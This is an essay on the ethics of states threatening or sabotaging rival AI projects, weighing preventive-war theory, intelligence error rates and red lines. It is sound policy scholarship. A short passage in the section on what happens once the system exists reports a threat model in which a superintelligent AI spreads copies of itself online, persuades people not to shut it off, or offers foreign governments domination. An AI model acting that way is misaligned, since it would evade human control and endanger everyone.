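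In the same programme, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, gives a less flattering example. She says Japan attacked Pearl Harbor because it expected a war with the United States sooner or later and wanted to weaken its enemy first. She still thinks the case for waiting is weaker now that small groups can do as much damage as states once could.

Governments often prefer "pre-emptive" to "preventive" because it sounds more defensive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as "AI preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, both are prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that powerful nations would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But a rival can be about to gain that power without being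 about to attack.

### What waiting for an attack achieves

Suppose a woman fears that a man who has threatened her will try to kill her. If she waits until he comes at her with a knife, she can see that he meant it. By then it is also too late to move house or call the police, so she has no choice but to defend herself. He has also begun to do something wrong, which makes hurting him much easier to justify. Requiring her to wait therefore tests the evidence of his intent, the necessity of force and his conduct all at once. This is convenient because, with an ordinary attacker, all three conditions are usually met at about the same time.

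If saboteurs can stop an AI project only before the system is finished, force becomes necessary very early. Good evidence of the danger may come very late, because people may not know how dangerous the system is until it is running. It is also unclear when the project's owners begin to wrong anybody, if they ever do.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer replaced imminence with "sufficient threat". The other side must clearly intend to do harm, and its preparations must be far enough along to make this intention dangerous. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must also greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought Israel met this standard in 1967 even if its enemies were not about to attack that day. He did not think a state may go to war simply because a rival is growing stronger.

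A race to superintelligence could well satisfy Walzer's requirements about preparation and delay, but an intention to do harm is harder to find. A government may want to be first because it fears being second, or because it hopes to become so powerful that it never has to fight. That hope is alarming, but it isn't a plan to attack. And if the danger is that the makers will lose control of their system, there may be no hostile intention at all.

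A defender could reply that Walzer was writing about armies, which do little harm until someone orders them to, so a hostile intention is the best evidence that harm will follow. If an AI system could do harm without anybody intending it, it seems odd to insist on finding an intention before trying to stop it. This reply seems right about accidents, but it doesn't support the use of force by a state that only fears being dominated.

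### How much a state must know

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, treats imminence as a rule of thumb about evidence. Suppose a state knew with mathematical certainty that another was preparing to attack it in two years. Suppose also that attacking now would cost far fewer lives than waiting, and that nothing else would prevent the war. Dipert sees no reason why the two years should matter. Real governments never know this much, and the further off an attack is, the more time they have to find out that they were wrong. So they should normally wait, unless waiting is very dangerous.

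In his view, a state may attack preventively if the threat to its existence is substantial, the threatened attack will eventually come and be unjust, and waiting would seriously increase the risk. The state must also have strong grounds for believing all of this. Its leader's feeling of certainty is not enough. She must have looked for evidence against her view, and her sources must usually have been right in the past.

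A government that meets this standard can still be mistaken. Dipert thinks it was reasonable in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, although it had none. But he doubts that chemical weapons alone were enough of a threat to justify war, and he thinks the evidence about nuclear and biological weapons was almost certainly too weak. He also recalls that in 1953, after the Soviet Union had acquired the hydrogen bomb, almost none of President Eisenhower's advisers shared his belief that the Soviets could be deterred. A preventive attack would have killed a great many people, and the war it was meant to prevent never came.

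The closest precedent for striking an AI facility is probably Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. According to Dipert, most observers, including Walzer, have thought the strike justified, although the United States and the United Nations condemned it at the time. The target was a building that Israel could destroy without invading Iraq. Dipert would judge the strike by how likely Iraq was to attack Israel with nuclear weapons, how far construction had gone and how many civilians were at risk. The likelihood of an attack would be much harder to judge for a data centre, because people use AI for nearly everything. Even if only the United States had superintelligence, there would be no record of how governments with superintelligence usually behave.

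One premise Delaney lists for the deterrence argument is that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered in that case. To meet Dipert's standard, China would also need good evidence that this expectation was correct, from sources with a record of being right. Its intelligence services might have such a record on where American data centres are and how many chips they contain, but nobody has a record of predicting what a government would do with a power that no government has ever had.

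Dipert has a good answer to people who think the standard is always too high. Governments once went to war on a messenger's report that an enemy had attacked a distant border, and modern surveillance can give better evidence of a future attack than those governments had of a past one. This is plausible for missiles, which satellites can photograph, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses this weakness in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

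Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states to escalate early or by mistake, though they say the race to superintelligence creates this risk whether or not anyone adopts their scheme. They may be right, but confusion doesn't excuse a state that sabotages a harmless project. Their better answer is to reduce the confusion through inspections and other verification. Rodin similarly thinks a government without good intelligence is dangerous because it feels vulnerable, and he praises the Obama-era nuclear agreement with Iran for letting each side see more of what was happening. On this view, the espionage at the bottom of the escalation ladder may do a good deal to prevent unjustified attacks.

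Dipert also argues that a state probably doesn't have good enough evidence to attack if it can't convince friendly governments that have their own intelligence services. This test is imperfect, since allies may rely on the same faulty source. It should work better when the danger is losing control of an AI than when it is one state's dominance, because the leading state's allies have as much reason as anyone to fear an uncontrolled AI but may be happy for their friend to dominate.

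### Whether the rival has to have done something wrong

Rodin agrees that imminence is partly about evidence. He imagines someone who starts a machine that will kill its victim in a year. Rodin thinks the victim may use force now if that is the only way to save himself, since the attacker has already set the killing in motion.

But Rodin denies that certainty about the future is enough. In one of his examples, he is having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous man, and sees the husband looking through papers that include an incriminating letter. Rodin knows almost for certain that the husband will find the letter, fly into a rage and try to kill him. Most of us would still think it wrong to shoot the husband at that point, because he has a right not to be killed and hasn't yet done anything to lose it. For Rodin, people become liable to defensive force only by taking a wrongful step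 for which they are responsible.

Dipert offers examples that seem to point the other way. In one, a neighbour who has attacked your family before and sworn to do it again takes delivery of a mortar. In another, you have overwhelming evidence that some travellers you meet are planning mass murder, although so far they are carrying only box cutters, which are legal. Dipert thinks you may use deadly force if nothing else would stop them. This seems right, but the neighbour and the travellers have already taken steps that Rodin could count as wrongful. Even the state in Dipert's imaginary case of perfect knowledge is already preparing to attack. So the examples show that a victim needn't wait until the last moment, but not that it's permissible to attack someone who has done nothing wrong.

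McMahan's account of liability leads to a similar worry. If people become liable by being responsible for an unjust threat, a preventive war may kill soldiers who are not responsible for one, because their government has not yet threatened anyone. Dipert reports that McMahan would permit preventive war in rare cases, while stressing how bad states are at predicting what their adversaries will do. One reply is that some soldiers are responsible for a threat well before an attack, such as an officer who spends two years planning an unjust invasion. But the conscripts who will take part may know nothing about the plan.

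One could also reply that Rodin has shown only that killing the husband would not be self-defence. If finding the letter would make the husband destroy a city, most people would probably think it right to stop him by force, even before he had done anything. They would be treating his death as a lesser evil, and whoever killed him would owe him something like an apology. A state could defend sabotage in the same way, but it could not then discount the deaths of the people at the facility by claiming that they were liable to be killed.

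### The danger of a general licence

If one state may attack a rival because it fears what the rival will do later, the rival may presumably attack for the same reason. The American philosopher David Luban worried in 2004 that giving "a green light to preventive war" would make war frequent and routine. He would allow an exception for rogue states, whose ideology and past violence make their growing arsenals especially dangerous. Neither the United States nor China would easily fit this exception just because it was ahead in AI.

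Rodin, too, says that a general permission would be destabilising for long-standing enemies such as India and Pakistan, since each has grounds to suspect the other. But he doesn't put much weight on the argument, because he thinks we have little good evidence about the long-term effects of such rules and that people can make up plausible arguments on both sides.

Dipert tried to test the question with computer simulations of a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to attack each other. The basic strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, with occasional random attacks and ceasefires. Dipert compared this with strategies that, when the opponent was going to attack in the next move or two, attacked first between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. These strategies also attacked by mistake between 1 and 20 per cent of the time. They often outperformed tit-for-tat,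 and with some settings they led to less total destruction than any similar strategy based on retaliation. But total destruction increased if the rate of mistakes rose much above 10 per cent, a figure that Dipert warns depends heavily on the other settings.

The simulations give a player some ability to see what its opponent is about to do. A real government has to guess, and its opponent may be changing its plans out of fear of that government. So Dipert shows that foresight would be useful to states if they had it, but this doesn't address Luban's worry about states that wrongly think they have it.

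Dipert also argues that a state that promised never to strike first would encourage its enemies to arm right up to the day of their attack. This is a reason not to rule out preventive force completely, but it is compatible with a rule that permits very little of it. A defender of AI sabotage can reasonably say that she is asking for only a little, since a permission to disable projects aimed at superintelligence is much narrower than a permission to invade. If every state used this permission properly, nobody would build superintelligence, which isn't obviously a disaster. But the states would have to agree on which projects it covered, and each would be tempted to include whatever its rival was doing best.

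Another argument for preventive force treats hostile intentions combined with preparations as a kind of conspiracy, which is wrong even before any attack. Rodin thinks this leads to a paradox. A state with a published doctrine of preventive war has also declared that it will attack and has prepared to do so. If that makes an enemy liable to attack, it makes the state liable too, and the enemy's preparations then look like self-defence. An obvious reply is that preparing to stop a crime is different from preparing to commit one. Rodin doubts that this helps when two suspicious rivals are escalating together, because each can cite the other's preparations as the reason for its own. A state that was racing to build superintelligence while preparing to sabotage its rival's project would have a particularly weak claim to be merely preventing a wrong.

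### Whether building superintelligence wrongs other states

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) gave RAND's early response to *Superintelligence Strategy* in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival threatening to sabotage its project is only trying to preserve some balance of power. They add that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war, since the winner might become able to defeat nuclear deterrence and destroy its rivals.

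Unilateral, coercive sabotage can still be self-defence, just as it is self-defence to knock a gun out of an attacker's hand. The dispute is over whether a state that builds superintelligence has already done something that entitles others to coerce it. The answer may differ between the two dangers the scheme is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the claim about dominance by pointing out that states can't trust each other. Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This explains why Russia would be afraid, but a state can fear another that hasn't wronged it. Rodin specifically rejects attacks on states that may become more likely to attack because the balance of power is shifting, or that will acquire weapons they may be tempted to use. A lead in AI seems at first to be such a case.

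The best argument for Hendrycks and Khoja is that total dominance is different from an ordinary lead. Suppose a man secretly copies the keys to every house in his town. Even if he means to use them only in emergencies and never burgles anyone, his neighbours could complain that he had put them all at his mercy without asking. Similarly, a government that set out to make every other country permanently dependent on its goodwill would wrong them even if it never attacked. Walzer requires an intention to injure, which could perhaps include an intention to rule.

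But rivals would need evidence of that intention. Companies do much of the work on advanced AI, and they mostly say they want to sell useful products and cure diseases. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a temporary lead in AI could become durable because AI systems will help to build better ones. An official in Beijing might take this as a declaration of intent, but it could equally be a forecast, or a warning about what would happen if somebody else got there first. A government could remove some doubt by offering to share control of the technology. If it refused every such offer, its rivals would have better grounds for suspicion.

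An accidental loss of control gives other states a different complaint. Suppose a country is filling a reservoir behind a dam, and engineers abroad believe the dam will burst and flood a valley in the country downstream. The builders mean no harm, and they would lose their own villages too. But they are already imposing a serious risk on people who never agreed to it. If they ignored every warning and nothing else would prevent the flood, it seems permissible for the downstream country to open the sluices.

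The dam is like Rodin's machine that kills in a year's time, because once the reservoir is full, people will die without anyone making a further decision. An uncontrolled AI would be similar. If a government used AI to gain dominance, the harm would depend on what it later chose to do with its power, and it might still choose well. The requirement of a wrongful step, which seems to be the most serious objection to preventive force, is therefore easier to meet when the danger is an accident, even though the builders' motives may be better.

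The comparison also shows that the downstream country should first ask for a stronger dam. Countries usually respond to dangerous foreign factories and power stations by demanding better safety measures, and the case for force depends on that demand having failed. A developer could satisfy such a demand by making its project safer, or by pausing until it knew how to. Safety measures could not make a bid for dominance acceptable, because the better the bid worked, the more other states would have to fear.

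One complication is that Rodin's killer knows what his machine does, whereas AI developers may sincerely believe their system is safe. If they have good reasons for this belief, they are more like a driver whose brakes fail without warning than a drunk driver. Others could still try to stop the car, but they should be more reluctant to hurt the driver. Another complication is that the saboteur may be taking the same risk. A government that wrecked its rival's unsafe project and then finished its own, equally unsafe one would have protected nobody.

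### One flagged project in three

Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an "intelligence recursion" as a red line, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. They think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs doing this. Even if they are right, a government would have to know that the fleet existed and what it was doing.

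An example with invented numbers shows how hard this might be. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 suspect projects are dangerous. An intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, but it also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |

Only 90 of the 270 flagged projects are dangerous. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong twice as often as it was right, because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. Dipert would not accept this error rate. He says that being "somewhat likely" to face an attack is never enough, and he suggests, based on his simulations, that about 90 per cent of preventive attacks would have to be correct.

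To reach 90 per cent in this example, the agency would have to cut its false alarms from 20 per cent of harmless projects to about 1 per cent. Alternatively, it could ask for independent confirmation. If a second source with the same error rates also flagged a project, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to 69 per cent, and a third would raise it to 91 per cent. But the sources would have to be independent, so three agencies that had all spoken to the same disgruntled engineer would count as one source.

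Whether one in three is good enough depends partly on the harms. Let *d* be the chance that a flagged project is dangerous, *e* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *A* the harm that a dangerous project would do and *R* the harm of the sabotage. Then sabotage prevents more harm than it causes, on average, if

*deA* > *R*.

If *d* is one third and *e* is one half, the harm from a dangerous project has to be more than six times the harm from sabotage for sabotage to be justified. If a dangerous project would kill a million people, a strike that kills 1,000 would save about 167,000 lives on average. If the project would kill only 3,000, the same strike would save 500 lives on average and kill 1,000. And if the strike had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 5 million people, *R* would be about 501,000, so the strike would be wrong even if the project would kill a million.

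With high enough stakes, however, the calculation would justify far too many strikes. A project the agency did not flag still has a 10 in 730 chance, or about 1.4 per cent, of being dangerous. If a dangerous project would kill a million people, a strike on an unflagged one would save about 6,800 lives on average and kill 1,000. So a government that relied only on expected harm should bomb projects its own intelligence service had cleared. I doubt any defender of sabotage would accept this.

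One problem with this argument is that the deaths on each side are morally different. Rodin distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits what a defender may do to an attacker, from wide proportionality, which limits the side effects on everybody else. Someone defending herself may do more harm to an attacker than to a passer-by. If a government strikes a harmless project, the technicians it kills are bystanders, however confident the intelligence report was. A government that strikes when there is only a one-in-three chance that the project is dangerous should therefore expect most of the people it kills to be bystanders.

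The government might also do better to wait. Suppose a month's delay would allow a second, independent check with the same error rates, but would reduce the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 40 per cent. The expected benefit of striking now is *A*/6 − *R*. The expected benefit of waiting, and striking only if the second check agrees, is about 0.12*A* − 0.43*R*. Waiting is therefore better unless a dangerous project would do more than about twelve times as much harm as the strike. This supports Dipert's view that urgency depends on the quality of the evidence and the cost of delay. It also implies, uncomfortably, that the leaders who fear the greatest catastrophe have the least reason to check whether they are right.

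Poor evidence can also bring back Kavka's paradox. A government might threaten to sabotage every flagged project because it thought only a strict policy would deter its rivals. If it meant this, it would intend to do something it knew would usually be a mistake. It could instead promise to act only on overwhelming evidence, which would be a better intention, but its rivals would then have a strong incentive to hide the evidence.

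### Which states are tempted to strike

A state may feel great pressure to attack but have little justification for doing so. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the development of AGI is unlikely to lead to preventive war, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

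Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes from RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. As Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430*, the pressure to attack depends on four variables:

- What kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect.
- How well the available forms of attack would work.
- What those attacks would cost.
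- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or at least expect it to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

The pressure to strike early is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting benefit to whoever gets it first. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that has fallen behind can expect to catch up.

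Some of these variables also matter morally. An attack that wouldn't work can't be necessary, and one that does more harm is less likely to be proportionate. But the variables mostly describe what leaders believe, and a leader may strike because of a mistaken belief about what AGI will do. Clark sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that powerful AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but it would seem crazy not to tell them.

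The finding about monopolies is a problem for the defence of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a state that sabotages its rival's project to avoid being dominated, but the study suggests that preventive attacks are more likely to come from the state that is already ahead and wants to keep others behind. Such a state could hardly claim to be preserving a balance of power. It would be doing what Hendrycks and Khoja accuse the other side of doing, and on their view its rivals might be entitled to sabotage it.

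The study also proposes reducing the danger by making attacks harder. If AGI depends on very large data centres, a government could spread them out, fortify them and build spares. The Emirates are reportedly considering much the same for Stargate. These measures make AI projects less tempting to attack, and they protect reckless projects as well as harmless ones. That is a good reason to prefer them if most preventive attacks would be mistaken, but it counts against them if the greater danger is that someone will lose control of an AI.

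Force is also unnecessary if something gentler would work. Rodin says a fast runner who can escape an attacker should run rather than kill him. He thinks the 2026 war against Iran failed this test, because the earlier nuclear agreement had already limited Iran's uranium enrichment and allowed inspections. For AI, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience (which Frelinger and Mueller also favour) instead of threats of preventive war.

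Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states won't accept voluntary limits unless somebody can detect and stop violations, so the threat of sabotage makes an agreement possible. This may be true, but it only supports making the threat. Before carrying it out, a state still has to ask whether any peaceful option is left. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, on most projections, getting from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence would take months or years, which they count as plenty of time for sabotage, though it might be plenty of time for talks as well.

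According to Hendrycks and Khoja, their critics at RAND, Rehman and colleagues, argue that a state loses about as much by abandoning its AI project as by having it sabotaged. If so, the state may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage, and the deterrer will often have to decide whether to carry out its threat. Nuclear powers could hope never to face that decision, but with AI, states might have to consider the ethics of preventive force every few years.

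### Force that kills nobody

Nearly all of these writers are discussing war, and their objections are strongest when the force is deadly. It would be wrong for Rodin to shoot the jealous husband, but few people would object if he hid the letter or unloaded the husband's gun. The husband has still done nothing wrong and Rodin's evidence is no better, but these acts do much less harm.

The inequality above gives the same result, because the smaller *R* is, the smaller *d* can be. Governments also seem to reason like this. In 1962, President Kennedy responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade instead of the bombing that some of his generals wanted. Dipert points out that the missiles posed no imminent threat, and that a blockade is an act of war, yet most people think Kennedy was justified. (Dipert isn't sure, because the Soviets might have been deterred anyway and Kennedy had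 not exhausted diplomacy.)

So a state might be entitled to corrupt a training run, or cut off a data centre's supply of chips, on evidence far too weak to justify a missile strike. It would still need some evidence, and more if the project were doing obvious good, such as developing medicines. But if the project turned out to be harmless, the state could admit what it had done and compensate the owners for the lost months, whereas it could not compensate a technician killed by a missile.

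## When the threat reaches further than the justified act

A government might have good evidence that a rival's AI project is dangerous, choose a gentle way to disable it and take care to spare bystanders. Its threat could still be wrong if it threatened to do more than that. The argument for threatening AI projects excludes this case, because its last premise is that the threat commits the deterrer only to permissible sabotage.

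We have no reason to expect that the harm needed to deter someone will be one that is right to inflict. A landlord is entitled to evict a tenant who refuses to pay the rent, but if the tenant was about to move out anyway, she may be tempted to threaten to burn his furniture. A government is in a similar position if its rival isn't much afraid of sabotage.

### If sabotage doesn't stop the project

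The escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe ends with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis thinks a deterrer would probably have to threaten such attacks. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers watch a system's performance closely during training, so they might well notice tampering, and they could then go back to the last good version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other's projects, and both carry on more slowly. He admits the sample is small, but even missile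 strikes have not halted AI development in any game he has seen.

Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere, and might eventually spread the work over so many sites that no single strike would matter much.

An attempt is worth *sB* − *c* − *pH* to the rival. Suppose that it values winning the race (*B*) at 100, that the project costs 5 (*c*), and that sabotage would reduce its chance of success (*s*) from 80 to 60 per cent. Even with sabotage, the project is still worth 55, compared with 0 for giving up. To deter the rival, the deterrer must add a punishment with an expected harm (*pH*) of more than 55. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that she would inflict it, the harm (*H*) has to be more than 110, which exceeds the value of winning. It has to be greater still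 if the rival expects somebody else to dominate it once it gives up.

If winning means permanent security, a punishment on this scale might have to destroy a country's power grid or its cities. The deterrer would carry it out only after sabotage had failed, so it probably wouldn't stop the work, and it would harm people who had no say in the project. It would also invite heavy retaliation. Both paradoxes therefore return. It might be right and rational to form the intention to punish, but wrong and irrational to act on it.

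However, the rival's leaders might abandon the project to end the attacks on their country. The deterrer would then have a reason to carry out her threat, and if that reason was strong enough, Gauthier's paradox would not arise. Kavka's paradox still could, because she would be harming civilians to pressure their leaders. Milder punishments such as trade sanctions don't raise either paradox in a serious form, but they are unlikely to outweigh the attraction of winning.

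Attacks that stop a project can also go much too far. Delaney's list of actions that China might take against American AI development includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high above the United States. He thinks the worst of these are by far the least likely. The high-altitude explosions would damage electronics across the country and might set AI back by years, so they would count as denial. But they would presumably also wreck equipment in hospitals and waterworks. A government that could deter its rival only by threatening such explosions would face Kavka's paradox, even though its threat was aimed at stopping the project.

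### Intending to stop a project by whatever means are left

The mild forms of sabotage may not remain available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that security at AI projects is likely to improve, partly because AI systems can find and fix software weaknesses. Better surveillance may also make it harder to recruit insiders or tamper with equipment. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage both stop working, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. They imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a very advanced system in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it to uphold deterrence, risking a nuclear war.

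This raises a problem about what the deterrer originally intended. Suppose she announced that she would stop any project of a certain kind, expecting to use a computer virus. Years later the virus no longer works, and she has only missiles. If she meant to stop the project by any means necessary, she had already committed herself to using missiles, even if she disliked the idea. If she meant to stop it only without causing unacceptable harm, she had made no such commitment. The two intentions may have felt the same to her while the virus still worked.

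A missile strike could still be justified if the danger was great enough and the evidence good enough. But when it would not be justified, a deterrer who intends to do whatever it takes intends something wrong, and this may deter a rival better than the more scrupulous intention would. Kavka's paradox then arises again, and so does Gauthier's if the strike would harm the deterrer more than it benefited her.

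Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Abecassis that threats can be worth making even if they don't stop a determined rival. Threats can force the rival to spend money on protection and steer it away from especially risky methods, such as leaving AI systems to design their successors. This is a good reply for a government that will accept a modest deterrent. Such a government can limit its threat to covert interference, which may not commit it to doing anything wrong.

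But Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that if a rival fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerence and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They don't list the steps, which would presumably have to be harsher than those the fortifications had defeated. It also seems unfair to treat the fortifications as evidence of belligerence. A government may fortify its data centres because someone has threatened to attack them. The Emirates are reportedly planning to fortify theirs after Iran's threats against Stargate.

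A modest threat is also easier to prepare for, because a rival that knows the harshest thing a conscientious government would do needs only to be able to withstand that. The government therefore has a reason to leave some doubt about where it would stop. It can do this without intending anything wrong, much as Lewis thought a nuclear power could aim only at military targets while its enemy worried that it might not stop there. But McMahan's objection about risk then applies. A government that benefits from the fear that it will do something terrible has to ask how likely it is to do it, particularly if it has trained people and bought weapons to make the fear plausible.

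### Once the system exists

Hendrycks and Khoja call their scheme pre-emption, but a strike on a data centre can pre-empt a danger only while the danger depends on that data centre. An AI system consists largely of its weights, a file of numbers that its developers can copy. Once they have copied it elsewhere, destroying the building where they trained the system may achieve nothing except revenge.

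In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that there might be little time to act if the danger is loss of control. A superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people not to switch it off. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments with instructions for using it and a promise of world domination. They conclude that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

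If the danger is dominance, the winner could use the system to protect itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes the objection that a country able to finish before its rivals strike could then prevent them from striking at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more formal version. It starts with a nuclear power that is considering a first strike. Suppose the strike would destroy the enemy's weapons with probability *π* and bring a prize worth *V*, but would otherwise lead to damage *D*, and would cost *I* to launch in any case. Attacking pays only if

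*πV* > (1 − *π*)*D* + *I*.

With *π* at 10 per cent, *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. So the threat of retaliation protects the enemy as long as its weapons are likely to survive. The paper then assumes that a country that has lost the race to AGI cannot make a comparable threat, because the winner dominates it in every field. If the winner instead loses control of its system, both countries are ruined.

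A deterrer might still be tempted to threaten that she will retaliate even after the system is finished. If her threat expired then, her rival would have a reason to work faster and in secret, which she should want to avoid when safety is a worry. She could remove this reason by promising to attack anyway. But if the rival finished despite the threat, she would gain nothing by attacking, and the rival might now be able to crush her in return. Since the rival can see this, the threat would raise Gauthier's paradox almost as he first described it.

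Whether it also raises Kavka's paradox depends on what she would attack. As before, wrecking an empty data centre in revenge raises it only in a mild form. Attacking twenty sites near people's homes would kill people for no purpose, like nuclear retaliation on a smaller scale. It would be especially hard to defend after a loss of control, when the residents would already be in as much danger from the AI system as the attackers.

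In practice, it will rarely be obvious that a strike has come too late. Even a stolen or copied system needs computers to run on, so destroying most of a rival's data centres might limit what the system could do. Suppose a strike would kill 1,000 people and the system would otherwise kill a million. By the test of expected harm, the strike is worthwhile if it has more than one chance in a thousand of succeeding. Lewis similarly argued that a commander-in-chief would not know enough after a nuclear attack to be sure that firing back was useless. Neither paradox arises until the deterrer has good reason to think that the strike would be futile or would do more harm than good. But this gives an angry government an easy excuse, since it could nearly always claim that a strike might still do some good.

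A deterrer can also act preventively at this stage by stealing the AI system's weights. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending the scheme, suggests that this is arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If the danger is dominance, theft could work even after the system is finished, and it needn't hurt anyone. It may not be enough for a country with few advanced chips, as Delaney notes of China. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, theft would be a terrible idea, because two countries would then be running it.

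### Red lines and the reasons behind them

A deterrer has to decide what will trigger the sabotage. She might intend to sabotage any project that crosses a red line, or to do so only if sabotage would then be justified. Her condition is coarse if it covers both cases where sabotage would be right and cases where it would be wrong, and fine-grained if it covers only cases where sabotage would be right.

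Speed limits are coarse rules. An officer who stops everyone driving above seventy miles an hour will stop some people who are driving safely, and perhaps someone rushing a sick child to hospital. People accept this because drivers know exactly what the limit is, officers can enforce it without much argument, and a mistake means a fine and a half-hour delay. The case for a coarse rule is much weaker when the penalty is a missile strike, because a mistake does far more harm.

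Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at fully autonomous AI research. A project could cross it while its owners let in foreign inspectors, or ran the systems in isolation with good safeguards. The owners might have offered to stop if others did, or the only remaining way to disable the project might cut off electricity to several hospitals. A government that intended to sabotage every project that crossed the line would intend to sabotage these too.

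The deterrer might protest that it intends only to enforce its red line, not to attack hospitals or harmless research. This is like a man who intends to shoot whoever next comes through his front door but says he doesn't intend to shoot the postman. If he sees the postman come in, his plan is still to shoot. If he can't see who it is, the question is whether he may shoot on such poor evidence, which is the problem of false alarms. A coarse condition creates a further problem because it commits the deterrer to ignoring things it knows.

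Kavka's paradox arises if the coarse threat deters better. Suppose a rival has a 30 per cent chance of crossing the line if the deterrer intends to commit sabotage only when it is justified, and a 10 per cent chance if she intends to do so whether or not it is justified. Suppose also that sabotage would be wrong in three out of ten crossings.

| | Line crossed | Justified sabotage | Wrongful sabotage |
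|---|---|---|---|
| She acts only if it is justified | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| She acts whenever the line is crossed | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The coarse intention leads to fewer dangerous projects and less sabotage overall, so she may have good reason to form it. She would then intend to do something she knows would be wrong in three cases out of ten. This is a weaker form of Kavka's paradox, because his definition requires the deterrer to have conclusive reasons against acting whenever the offence takes place, and she would have them only some of the time. Gauthier's paradox would arise only if she stood to lose by sabotaging a harmless project, and she might instead gain by holding back a competitor.

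Besides mixing its project with ordinary services, a rival could exploit a finely drawn condition by advancing in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem" and note that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, agrees that gradual progress makes it hard to say at any point that a rival has crossed the line.

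Abecassis also thinks the proposed line comes far too late. By the time thousands of AI systems are doing research on their own, a rival may have very little time to notice and respond. But he sees no easy way to draw an earlier line based on what AI systems can do. A system that is unusually good at programming is likely to be good at AI research too, whatever its developers intended. Developers can't predict how good their next system will be at particular tasks, and it may improve considerably after training as people find better ways to use it.

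He would prefer a line that is easier to monitor, such as a limit on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in one place. This would also leave more time, but it would make the moral problem worse. A big data centre is much weaker evidence of danger than a fleet of autonomous researchers, so a limit on data centres would cover far more projects that it would be wrong to sabotage. An international agreement would help, since a country that had signed it could hardly complain when others enforced it. But a country that had not signed would have broken no promise, and Abecassis begins his essay with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that signatories should be willing to bomb a data centre in such a country.

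Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI publication, say that a regime of sabotage threats would be stable only if countries could see a great deal of one another's projects. They add that security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but poor enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Visibility also matters for the morality of the threat, because a government that can't see inside a project has to set a coarse condition for its threat, based on crude signs such as the project's size or electricity consumption.

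Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics of their red lines by arguing that deterrence doesn't need precise ones. Laws often use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable", and American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No one seems eager to test that threshold. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a government could intend to act only when justified but keep its announcements vague, so that its rivals would know only that they were taking a risk.

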